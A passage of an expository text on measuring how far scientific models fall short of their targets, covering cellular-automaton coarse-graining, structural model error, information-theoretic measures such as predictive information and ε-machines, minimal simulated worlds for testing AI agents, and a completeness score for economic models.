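A model can also satisfy the condition while giving almost no information about the system. Under rule 110, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. We can therefore group the cells in fives, mark the blocks that read 01010 and forecast that no marked blocks will appear from the first coarse step onwards. The forecast is always right, but the model is as useless as the one that stored only the weather's coin toss. Yet it is Israeli and Goldenfeld's only proven case of an irreducible elementary rule with a reducible simplification. They also found exact models of rule 110 that keep everything of long-run importance, but these save much less work. With blocks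 of 12 cells, such a model can drop 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks. Wolfram calls savings of this sort "superficial reducibility", because they reduce the work by a constant factor but it still grows with the number of steps.

Other simplifications are both exact and informative. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only the number of cars in each pair (zero, one or two). These counts follow an exact rule of their own and distinguish empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams.

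The score of 240 out of 256 therefore includes models that differ greatly in value. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for simplifications that are themselves elementary rules, using blocks of up to seven cells where the earlier search had stopped at four. Blocks of seven cells can be labelled black or white in about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ ways, so their program abandons a labelling as soon as it breaks the condition. They found 56 more pairs in which one rule simplifies to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. In 32 of those pairs, the simpler rule turns the whole row one colour in a single step. In the rest, it leaves cells unchanged, swaps the colours, shifts the row sideways or lets solid stretches of one colour shrink.

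Song and Grochow also failed to simplify the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not. These are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. As of 2020, nobody had proved that these rules can't be simplified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they could be with larger blocks. The failures also aren't limited to rules with complex behaviour, since rule 154 belongs to class 2, whose long-run behaviour is simple.

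*Prediction* (2010) reports that a dynamical system picked at random from all possible ones is irreducible with probability 1. But the systems people study are not random picks, which also answers the earlier claim that almost no Markov chain can be lumped exactly. Using blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could simplify about a third of the 256 rules to a two-colour rule. When they drew four-colour rules at random, only about one in 16 million could be simplified. The rates differ because a rule for blocks inherits its structure from the rule for cells. With blocks of seven cells, the full table of results takes about 14.7 million bits to write out, but a short program can generate it from the original eight bits. Based on numerical experiments, Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every cellular automaton can be simplified at a large enough scale, though the simplification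 may be of the trivial kind.

Where someone has proved irreducibility, then, it sets a limit in principle, but only on how fast a model can forecast every detail of a system. A coarser forecast may escape that limit.

### Scoring a model that is slightly out of step

Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match because a cell that is either black or white leaves no obvious room for a small error. Most scientific models match their targets only approximately, and it helps to know how large the error is. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) proposes scores for causal models, which have to predict what happens when someone intervenes in a system as well as when it runs undisturbed.

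Their example is El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. A detailed model links wind speeds at many points on a grid to sea temperatures at the same points. A simplified model, which Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues built in 2016, has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. Suppose that somebody could set the winds. One route to a forecast is to run the detailed model and then simplify the temperatures it gives. The other is to simplify the winds first and then run the simple model. The commuting error is the distance between the two results, and the basic score takes the worst case, as the earlier measure for undisturbed systems did:

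$$d = \min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i,\,u}\;\operatorname{dist}\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big)\Big).$$

Here $M_L$ is the detailed model, $M_H$ is the simple model, $i$ is an intervention and $u$ stands for the background conditions. The functions $\tau$, $\omega$ and $\tau_U$ translate results, interventions and background conditions from the detailed level to the simple one. The minimum selects the translation of the background conditions that is most favourable to the simple model.

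A worst-case score can be too harsh because it counts even very unlikely ways of carrying out an intervention. For example, a room set to 70°F could reach that average with one corner very hot and the rest freezing, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average score. For each intervention in the simple model, it averages the error over the detailed ways of carrying out that intervention, weighted by how likely each is, and then it takes the largest of these averages. Another of their scores is the probability that the error exceeds some tolerance.

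The choice makes a large difference even in a tiny example. Suppose the earlier rule squares each of two whole numbers from 0 to 4, the model keeps only their average, and someone sets that average to 2. The model forecasts that the squares will average 4. Their true average is 4 if both numbers are 2, 5 if they are 1 and 3, and 8 if they are 0 and 4, so the worst error is 4. If the five possible ordered pairs are equally likely, the average error is 2. If both numbers are 2 with probability 0.8, and otherwise they are 1 and 3, the average error is 0.2.

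Scores of this kind also measure how close a model comes when an exact search finds no perfect one. Rule 30 is one of the 16 that nobody could simplify. Suppose we group its cells in pairs, keep only the right-hand cell of each pair, and forecast that after two steps each pair will have the value that the pair to its left has now. This forecast is wrong for 24 of the 64 possible patterns of three neighbouring pairs. That error rate of 37.5 per cent is poor, but better than the 50 per cent we would get by guessing. The worst-case score doesn't show this improvement, because it is the same for every model that is ever wrong about a black or white cell.

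The distance depends on what the modeller cares about. One researcher may give sea temperature a heavy weight and another may ignore it, so the same model can have two different scores. Distances can also differ between the detailed and simple models. Beckers and colleagues show that if a system is simplified exactly and a small error is then made in the simple model, the total error stays within the same bound, but if the small error is in the detailed model, simplification can magnify it.

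### When the equations are slightly wrong

In a chaotic system, repetition also magnifies any error in measuring the present, which is known as the butterfly effect. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that a tiny error in the equations, which they call structural model error, is worse. They illustrate it with two apprentices to Laplace's demon, neither of whom can measure the present exactly. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations, while the Freshman Apprentice's equations are slightly wrong.

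The apprentices have to forecast the number of fish in a pond. Let $r$ be the number as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. The Freshman thinks that it changes from week to week by the logistic map, a standard example of chaos:

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t).$$

If we write $u$ for the value on the right, the true equation in the case that Frigg and colleagues plot simplifies to

$$r_{t+1} = u - 0.02\,u(1-u).$$

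The two equations never differ by more than 0.005 over one week. The Freshman assumes that a model this close to the truth will give forecasts close to the truth. The table shows the pond's values from a starting value of 0.2 under the true equation, under the Freshman's equation, and under the true equation with an error of 0.001 in the starting value.

| Week | True equation, start 0.200 | Freshman's equation, start 0.200 | True equation, start 0.201 |
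|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.922 | 0.923 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| 6 | 0.896 | 0.971 | 0.940 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.402 | 0.686 |

Both errors ruin the forecast for week 8, but a forecaster can allow for an uncertain starting value by trying many possible values and reporting a probability for each outcome. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values through each equation and counted how many landed in each of 32 intervals. The Senior Apprentice's results spread out but still reflected where the true value was likely to be. The Freshman's results overlapped well with hers after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then he gave high probabilities to things that did not happen and a low one to what did, so anyone betting on his probabilities would have done worse than someone who admitted to knowing nothing.

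Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They conclude that nobody should rely on a nonlinear model's probabilities for decisions if the model has even the slightest structural error. They accept that one example can't establish this, since the logistic map might be unusual. Their general case rests on mathematical results about structural stability, a property many systems lack. A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations leave its overall pattern of behaviour intact.

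Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that nothing in the mathematics matches what Frigg and colleagues describe. They prove two theorems about the claims and conclude that both the example and the appeal to structural stability fail. Part of their argument is that the butterfly effect is alarming because almost every starting state near the true one leads far away. "Almost every" has a clear meaning here because there is a natural way to measure the size of a set of states. There is no equally natural way to measure the size of a set of equations, so it is unclear what it would mean for almost every slightly wrong equation to give a bad forecast. The weaker claim, that at least one slightly wrong equation gives a bad forecast, is much less worrying.

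Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin had replied differently in 2015. Climate scientists ask how long-run averages would change if, for example, the air held more carbon dioxide, not what the weather will be on a given day in 2100. The answer isn't supposed to depend on the exact state of the atmosphere today. In the fish example, the Freshman's equation gives an average of 0.5 over many years, and a first-order calculation for the true equation gives about 0.4975. The error that ruined his eight-week forecast barely affects his long-run average. A change to the equation can affect long-run behavior more, however. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.83, the population stops behaving chaotically and settles into a three-week cycle.

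Nabergall and colleagues also point out that to show people are changing the climate, scientists have to estimate what would have happened without human influence, and only a model can do that. Frigg and colleagues say they don't doubt human-caused climate change, but Nabergall and colleagues think the argument, if it worked, would undermine much of the evidence for it. This is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

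Structural model error is a practical obstacle to completeness. The Senior Apprentice has exactly the right equation, and the argument doesn't show that this is impossible. But a model that is close to the truth over one step won't necessarily forecast well over many, so a forecaster has to check its forecasts against data over the period that matters.

### Rosen's largest model

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen claimed that a complete model of some systems is impossible in principle. In *Life Itself* (1991), he calls a model simulable if a computer program can carry out everything in it, and he calls a system a mechanism if all its models are simulable. He argues that every mechanism has a largest model, which contains all its other models. If the only facts about the 12-switch world were the positions of its switches, its largest model would record all 12, and every other model would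 be a coarse-graining of that one. Rosen also argues that the largest model of a mechanism splits into smallest parts, and that putting those parts back together recovers the whole.

Rosen calls a system complex if it is not a mechanism. This is much narrower than the usual meaning, since it makes rule 110 simple. Such a system has at least one model that no program can simulate. He also holds that it has no largest model, so a modeller could keep adding models without ever capturing all of it.

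Rosen's main example is a living organism. Enzymes turn food into the materials a cell needs, but they wear out and must be replaced. Whatever replaces them also wears out and must be replaced. This chain can't be infinite, so Rosen concludes that it must close on itself, with each thing that drives a process in the organism produced by another process in the organism. He calls this closure to efficient causation. In his central proof, he argues that a mechanism can't contain such a loop, because its largest model splits into separate parts, which would break the loop. He concludes that organisms are not mechanisms and must have models that no computer can simulate.

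Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho examined this proof in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2006. They found that some of its central notions were ill defined and concluded that the proof was wrong. Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied in the same journal in 2007. He said their paper was full of errors and used the wrong definition of a mechanism, which made their assessment worthless. Chu and Ho published a second criticism later that year, questioning Rosen's assumption that, for a mechanism, taking a model apart and putting one together are exact opposites.

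Even if Louie is right about what Rosen meant by a mechanism, it doesn't follow that no program can contain the loop. Self-reference alone doesn't rule out such a program, because Kleene's theorem shows that programs can refer to themselves without an infinite regress. In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed a version of Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language in which every expression is in effect a program, and concluded that nothing in principle prevents it from being simulated. It is debatable whether their version captures everything Rosen meant, but the burden of proof is now on those who say that simulation is impossible.

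Finding a model that no program can simulate would not settle the question either, because the difficulty might belong to the model and not to the system it describes. *On the Inherent Incompleteness of Scientific Theories* (Mathen, 2004) describes a similar exchange in physics. Several researchers had found mathematical models of physical systems that lead to questions no algorithm can answer. The computer scientist Joseph Traub replied that a different model of the same system might avoid the problem. Rosen would have to rule out such alternatives to show that every possible model has the gap, and his proof is too disputed to do that.

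### Systems with no clear edge

Even a modeller who had a complete model might be unable to tell. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model in the earth sciences, in the sense of establishing that it is true. Mathematicians can verify a statement about a closed system because they have specified everything that matters in it, but natural systems are never closed. A groundwater model needs values for how easily water passes through each part of the rock, but engineers can measure this in only a few places, and influences nobody has thought of may be at work between them.

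Agreement with observations doesn't close the gap, because a false model can agree with them too. Two mistakes may cancel out, or two different models may fit the same data. Suppose that rain seeps evenly into the ground between two parallel rivers $L$ metres apart. If $R$ is the depth of water that seeps in each day and $T$ measures how easily the ground carries water sideways, then to a good approximation the water table halfway between the rivers stands above them by

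$$h = \frac{R L^2}{8T}.$$

With the rivers 1,000 metres apart, half a millimetre of water a day and a $T$ of 50 square metres a day, $h$ is 1.25 metres. Doubling both the water and $T$ leaves $h$ and the water level in every well between the rivers unchanged, so a modeller with only the well levels could not choose between the two models. But in the second model, twice as much water flows into the rivers, and a chemical spill would reach them in about half the time.

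Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that some models are better than others. They think models are most valuable as aids to thought, for example to show which measurements would be most useful. In the groundwater case, measuring the flow into the rivers could show which model was wrong.

Their argument is about what a modeller can know in principle. It shows that nobody could prove a model of an aquifer had no gap, not that every such model has one. It also applies beyond complex systems, because no finite set of observations proves any general theory, including the simplest law of physics. Complexity and openness make the problem worse in practice, because there are more unmeasured quantities to adjust and more outside influences to miss.

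### Whether simplification always distorts

In *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998) and later papers, the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers argues that a complex system is incompressible, meaning that no description simpler than the system can capture it fully. Every usable model therefore leaves something out. Because the system is nonlinear, a small omission can have large effects, so the modeller can't know how much the omitted part matters. The modeller also partly decides where the system ends, because a complex system is open and always exchanges things with its surroundings. Cilliers concludes that people who use models should be modest and take responsibility for what they choose to leave out. He does not conclude that all models are equally good.

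If "fully" means in every detail, the first step is true almost by definition, but the second doesn't follow from it. The coin-toss diary of wet and dry days is almost certainly incompressible, but a forecaster loses nothing by discarding it. Nonlinearity doesn't guarantee distortion either. In rule 146, changing a single block can alter more and more of the detailed pattern, yet the coarse pattern provably stays the same as long as the block was not all black either before or after the change. In this case, the modeller knows that the omitted detail makes exactly zero difference to the question the model answers.

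Such proofs are possible because the rule is known. People who model an economy or a forest have no complete rule to check a simplification against, so Cilliers's warning holds for them in practice. They can still compare the simplified model's forecasts with what happens, but this tests the model only under conditions that have already occurred. If something new enters from outside, a detail that was harmless to omit may start to matter.

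## How many bits does a model miss?

Suppose for now that a modeller knows the true probability of everything the target might do. The modeller can then use information theory to measure the gap between the model and the target in bits, and to separate what the model omits from what it gets wrong.

### Omission and error

In the weather example, feature A (warm or cold) stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and a fair coin toss decides feature B (wet or dry). Full knowledge of today's weather still leaves 1.469 bits of uncertainty about tomorrow's.

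Consider a model that stores A but sets its persistence at 0.7 instead of 0.9. As before, the loss of a forecast is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what then happened. On nine days in ten A stays the same, and the loss is $-\log_2 0.7 = 0.515$ bits. On the other day A changes, and the loss is $-\log_2 0.3 = 1.737$ bits. The average is 0.637 bits a day, compared with 0.469 for the true value. The difference of 0.168 bits a day is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's, it is

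$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same. Swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value, so it isn't an ordinary distance. If the true probability that A persists were 0.7 and the model's were 0.9, the divergence would be 0.222 bits a day. A model that gave change a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on the first day A changed.

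A gap of 0.168 bits a day typically adds up to about 10 bits over 60 days. The record of those days is then about a thousand times more probable under the right value than under the wrong one.

A model can also lose bits because it doesn't store something that matters. Let $M_t$ be what the model stores today, $X_t$ today's full state and $X_{t+1}$ tomorrow's. The model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

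$$\underbrace{H(X_{t+1}\mid M_t) - H(X_{t+1}\mid X_t)}_{\text{omission}} \;+\; \underbrace{D}_{\text{error}},$$

where $D$ is the divergence averaged over the model's states. The table applies this to five models of the weather.

| The model stores | Its probabilities | Omission | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0 | 0 |
| A | persistence of A set at 0.7 | 0 | 0.168 |
| A and B | persistence of B set at 0.7 | 0 | 0.126 |
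| "warm and wet" or not | correct | 0.359 | 0 |
| nothing | correct | 0.531 | 0 |

The model that stores both A and B records every detail of today's weather, but it forecasts worse than a correct model with half the memory because it treats coin tosses as if they followed a pattern. A model that stores A with the wrong persistence can still be useful, since any value between 0.5 and 0.999 gives better forecasts than storing nothing.

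### The least error for a given memory

A modeller who is short of memory has to omit something. Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1959, gives the least error that a given amount of memory allows. The modeller first chooses a measure of distortion, such as the share of details that the model gets wrong. If $\hat X$ is the model's version of $X$, the memory needed per item to keep the average distortion $d$ down to $D$ is

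$$R(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat X).$$

For fair coin tosses, with $D$ as the share of tosses that the model gets wrong, this becomes $R(D) = 1 - H_b(D)$, where $H_b(D)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $D$. Setting $R(D)$ to half a bit per toss gives $H_b(D) = 1/2$, so $D$ is about 0.11. Any model that stores only half a bit per toss therefore gets at least about 11 per cent of the tosses wrong.

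The obvious method, recording every other toss and guessing the rest, gets 25 per cent of tosses wrong. Recording tosses in groups works better. With a third of a bit per toss, for example, we could record one toss in three and guess the other two, which would get a third of all tosses wrong. Recording only whether heads or tails is in the majority in each group of three takes the same memory but gets a quarter wrong, because six of the eight possible groups contain exactly one toss that differs from the majority and the other two contain none. The lowest possible error rate with a third of a bit per toss is about 17 per cent, and only methods that use very long groups come close to it.

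An observer outside the 12-switch world who has ten bits of memory lacks at least two bits. Recording ten switches and guessing the other two gives one mistake on average. Recording nine switches and the majority position of the other three gives 0.75. By the same formula, no method can average fewer than about 0.3 mistakes.

### Counting only what helps prediction

This measure of distortion counts every wrong detail equally. In the weather example, an error about today's B counts as much as an error about today's A, although only A affects tomorrow. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby instead measure how much information the past carries about the future, which they call predictive information. They argue that an organism has no use for any other information about its past. In the weather example, the predictive information is 0.531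 bits, all of it in today's A.

Predictive information can be infinite. Suppose someone keeps tossing a coin whose bias they don't know. Each toss gives them a little more information about the bias, and so about all later tosses. The predictive information in their record grows without limit, by about half a bit each time the record doubles in length.

Tishby, Fernando Pereira and Bialek turned this idea into a way of choosing models in *The information bottleneck method*. Let $X$ be what the modeller observes, $Y$ what they want to predict and $T$ what the model stores. They look for the $T$ that minimises

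$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the size of the model, the second is its usefulness, and $\beta$ sets how many bits of storage a useful bit is worth. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains that $T$ can't carry more information about $Y$ than $X$ does, so there is a trade-off between a small model and a good forecast.

Suppose a forecaster covers many towns, and the weather in each town follows the example independently of the others. The table shows the most information about tomorrow's weather that the forecaster can keep with each amount of storage.

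| Bits stored per town | Bits about tomorrow's weather |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 |
| 0.5 | 0.303 |
| 1 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.531 |

A forecaster with 1 bit per town who tried to get as many of today's details right as possible would divide it equally between A and B. The forecaster would then get each feature wrong in about 11 per cent of towns and have only 0.303 bits of information per town about tomorrow, the same as if half a bit had been used on A alone.

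Each addition to storage also yields less useful information than the one before. The first small amount of memory yields 0.64 useful bits per bit stored, so the best model stores nothing if $\beta$ is below $1/0.64 = 1.56$. The last small amount before a full bit yields almost nothing, so the best model keeps all 0.531 useful bits only as $\beta$ grows without limit.

According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), Tishby and his colleagues seem to have chosen mutual information because it matched their intuitions about relevance, not because it solved a well-defined problem. Researchers later connected the method to a coding problem with logarithmic loss, the loss used here for forecasts.

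### The smallest perfect predictor

In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young described how to build the smallest model that keeps all the predictive information. They group two pasts together if both give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\text{past} \sim \text{past}' \iff P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}) = P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}').$$

Each group is called a causal state, although the definition concerns prediction, not causes. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine. The current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state, so a forecaster can keep the model up to date by observation alone.

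The statistical complexity, which is the entropy of the causal states, measures the model's memory in bits. In *Computational Mechanics*, Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no model of the past can predict equally well with less memory. A perfect predictor can't group two pasts that lead to different futures, so its states must be the causal states or finer divisions of them, and dividing a state never lowers the entropy. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (2000), they also explain that the information bottleneck's smallest solution is the causal states when $X$ is the past, $Y$ is the future and $\beta$ grows without limit.

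One of the examples that Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, use is the golden mean process. It produces a string of 0s and 1s in which a 0 is never followed by another 0, and each 1 is followed by either symbol with equal chance. Only the last symbol matters for the future, so there are two causal states, "last symbol 0" and "last symbol 1". Half of the 1s come just before a 0, and every 0 comes just after a 1, so a third of all symbols are 0s. The memory needed is therefore

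$$-\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 = 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

The next symbol is certain after a 0 and as uncertain as a fair coin toss after a 1. The average uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit per symbol, as *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* also reports. Knowing only how common each symbol is leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Remembering the last symbol therefore removes $0.918 - 0.667 = 0.252$ bits, which is all the predictive information there is.

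A forecaster needs 0.918 bits of memory to capture 0.252 bits of predictable structure because, on average, 2/3 of a bit of the memory can't be inferred from the future. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1. If the next symbol is 1, which happens two times in three, the last one was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no later symbol helps determine which. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) derives the same 2/3 of a bit and calls it the crypticity of the process. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) describes it as overhead that prediction requires. The forecaster can't drop this memory, because merging the two states would lose all 0.252 bits.

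Other processes divide their bits differently:

| Process | Memory needed | Predictive information | Uncertainty per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands 1 two times in three | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Golden mean process | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| Example weather | 1 | 0.531 | 1.469 |

In the even process, 1s come only in runs of even length. After an even number of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after an odd number it must be 1. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to predict the next one as well as possible. If the last hundred symbols are all 1s, a forecaster who remembers only those can't tell whether the length of the run so far is odd or even. But a forecaster who keeps track only of whether it is odd or even needs just two states to predict as well as possible.

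### When no finite memory is enough

Barnett and Crutchfield note that a process can have infinitely many causal states. A small change to the weather example produces such a process. Suppose the forecaster can observe A only through a faulty thermometer, which shows "warm" or "cold" correctly on 80 per cent of days, and has to predict the next reading.

Each reading changes the probability that today is really warm. That probability depends on the whole sequence of past readings and can take infinitely many values, each a separate causal state. Someone who remembers no readings has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. Remembering the last reading reduces this to 0.939 bits, the last two to 0.921 and the last three to 0.914. Any finite memory leaves the forecaster more uncertain than the full history would, but a large enough memory can make this gap as small as the forecaster likes.

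The real A still has only two states. To produce realistic thermometer readings, rather than predict actual ones, someone could simulate A and add random errors. Reproducing the readings takes one bit of memory, while predicting them perfectly takes infinitely many. The thermometer is therefore a counterexample to *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which treats prediction as equivalent to reproduction and so defines statistical complexity as the least information needed to reproduce a process.

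*Information-related complexity* (2013) analyses another process that has infinitely many causal states but only 0.678 bits of uncertainty per step. It also compares ε-machines using a relative entropy rate, which is the divergence per step. A modeller could use this rate to measure how much a finite approximation loses.

### Small worlds for testing an agent

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) extend the theory from forecasters that only observe to agents whose actions affect what they observe. They ask how small a simulated world can be if engineers use it to test an AI agent before deployment. The title refers to the thought experiment in which a computer feeds realistic sensations to a brain in a vat. An agent has contact with the world only through its actions and their outcomes, so if two simulations give the same probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions,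 no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

One way to shrink a simulation is to merge states that behave alike, which is the commuting condition again with actions added. But this doesn't always give the smallest possible simulation. Suppose a simulated world has four states, each of which determines the next outcome, a number from 1 to 4:

- State 1 gives 1 or 2 with equal probability.
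- State 2 gives 3 or 4 with equal probability.
- State 3 gives 1 or 3 with equal probability.
- State 4 gives 2 or 4 with equal probability.

No two of these states are alike, so none can be merged. But adding the probabilities for states 1 and 2 and subtracting those for state 3 gives exactly the probabilities for state 4. Three states are therefore enough if the fourth can be described as a mixture of them with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Rosas and colleagues show that a model with a finite number of states can always reach the smallest possible size in this way. However, nobody can run the simulation by picking states at random, because no state can occur with a probability of −1. The model gives correct probabilities for outcomes, but its internal states no longer describe anything that could be happening in the world.

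An engineer may instead want to know what the agent could learn. Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the agent's past actions and observations provide. They prove that there is a unique smallest predictive model, which Barnett and Crutchfield had called the ε-transducer. Each of its states groups histories of actions and outcomes that lead to the same predictions for every possible future course of action. This model includes everything the agent could learn about its world, but it can be much larger than the smallest simulation. The engineer can simulate the faulty thermometer's readings with two states, but an agent needs infinitely many to predict them perfectly.

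Engineers may also want to trace a bad outcome back to its causes, which is easiest with a model that can run backwards. Not every model can run backwards and still produce the same outcomes. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose.

Rosas and colleagues' main example is a robot with a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has $13!$, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. Rosas and colleagues claim that the robot needs to remember only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly $13^2 = 169$ states. Those counts are enough only for the robot's first pass through the deck. After that, the colours repeat in the same order, so an exact model has to store that order too. With seven red cards and six black ones,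 this takes fewer than 5,000 states, still a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion.

### How much structure each bit captures

Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, count a bit as more valuable if it describes several parts of a system at once. If all the parts are equally important, the utility of a description $d$ is the sum of the information it gives about each part:

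$$u(d) = \sum_{a} I(d;a).$$

Let $U(y)$ be the greatest utility that a description of $y$ bits can have. Its slope, $M(y) = U'(y)$, is the marginal utility of information, or how much utility each additional bit adds. Allen and colleagues illustrate this measure with systems of three switches, each equally likely to be on or off.

| System | Marginal utility of the first bit | Second bit | Third bit |
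|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent switches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three switches that always match | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two that match and one independent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| An even number always on | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The values for each system add up to 3, because each switch carries 1 bit on its own. A steep drop means a short description captures most of the system. When two switches match and the third is independent, the best short description starts with the matching pair.

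In the last system, any two switches are independent, but together they determine the third. This causes problems for an older measure, the complexity profile, which counts how much information groups of different sizes share and gives these three switches −1 bit in common. The marginal utility is never negative, but the figure of 1.5 is an upper limit that follows from general rules about information, and an actual description may fall short of it. For example, recording only whether all three switches are off takes 0.811 bits and has a utility of 0.934, or 1.15 per bit.

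These calculations again require probabilities. Allen and colleagues also allow other measures of information, including Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to a single record. In the 1970s, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a similar curve for single records. A partial description narrows the possibilities to a list that includes the actual record. For each length of description, the curve shows how many more bits it takes to pick the record out of the shortest such list. Suppose a diary of A covers 1,000 days and A changed 100 times. Stating the number of changes takes about 10 bits and narrows the list from $2^{1{,}000}$ possible diaries to about $2^{465}$, which saves about 535 bits. If the changes came at random times, each further bit of description saves only about one bit.

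Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal computer and, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge, no program can calculate it for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But the second program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. A modeller who finds a short description of a record therefore knows that the record's complexity is no higher than the description's length, but usually can't rule out a shorter description.

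### The choice of variables and the unknown truth

All of these figures depend on which variables the modeller chooses. If the robot could read the numbers and suits of its cards, it would need at least 6.2 billion states to predict them perfectly, even though the deck would be the same. Recording temperatures in tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees adds about $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits to each day's entropy, so a model that stored only "warm" or "cold" would miss about that much more. Predictive information is less sensitive to such choices, because it rises only if the finer readings contain more information about the future.

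Calculating the divergence, the predictive information or the causal states also requires the true probabilities. Someone who doesn't know them can still measure a model's average loss. The model that sets the persistence of A at 0.7 loses 1.637 bits a day, but no one could tell from that number alone that 1.469 of those bits come from chance and 0.168 from the model's error. A perfect model of different weather, in which A persisted with probability 0.84, would lose the same amount.

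## How is the gap measured when the true system is unknown?

To judge a model by its prediction error, we need to know how small the error could have been, because the error alone doesn't show whether the model is poor or the target is hard to predict. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predictions that are right 55 per cent of the time. That would be a remarkable success when predicting from past returns whether a share price will rise or fall, but a dismal failure when predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the Sun and the other planets.

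### The share of the achievable improvement

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a score that they call completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{irreducible}}}.$$

$E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude baseline, such as guessing at random, and $E_{\text{irreducible}}$ is the error of the best possible rule that uses the same inputs as the model. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 1 if it leaves only the irreducible error.

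Take the weather model that sets the persistence of A at 0.7 when the true value is 0.9. Giving warm and cold equal probabilities costs 1 bit a day, the model loses 0.637 bits, and the best forecast from today's weather loses 0.469. The score is

$$\frac{1 - 0.637}{1 - 0.469} = 0.68.$$

Predicting B as well would add 1 bit to all three errors and leave the score unchanged, so the model is not penalized for failing to predict a coin toss. The score also distinguishes this model from the perfect model of less persistent weather, which has the same error in bits per day but scores 1.

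The irreducible error is hard to find when the true probabilities are unknown. If the data contain many observations for each combination of inputs, Fudenberg and colleagues fill in a lookup table with the best prediction for each combination. A table for forecasting tomorrow's A from today's needs only two entries, one for how often a warm day follows a warm day and one for how often a warm day follows a cold day. The table requires no assumptions about how the inputs affect the outcome, so with enough data no other rule using the same inputs can predict better. To avoid rewarding memorisation, they divide the data into ten parts, fill in the table from nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has served as the test.

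When there are too few observations for a lookup table, a machine-learning algorithm can replace it. But the algorithm may predict less accurately than the best possible rule, which would make the model's score too high.

### Lotteries, games and coin flips

The first of their three applications is about risk. In an earlier experiment, 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, by stating the lowest sure payment they would prefer to the lottery. The baseline predicts that people value each lottery at its average payout. The model is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory, people judge gains and losses against a reference point, and they overweight some probabilities and underweight others.

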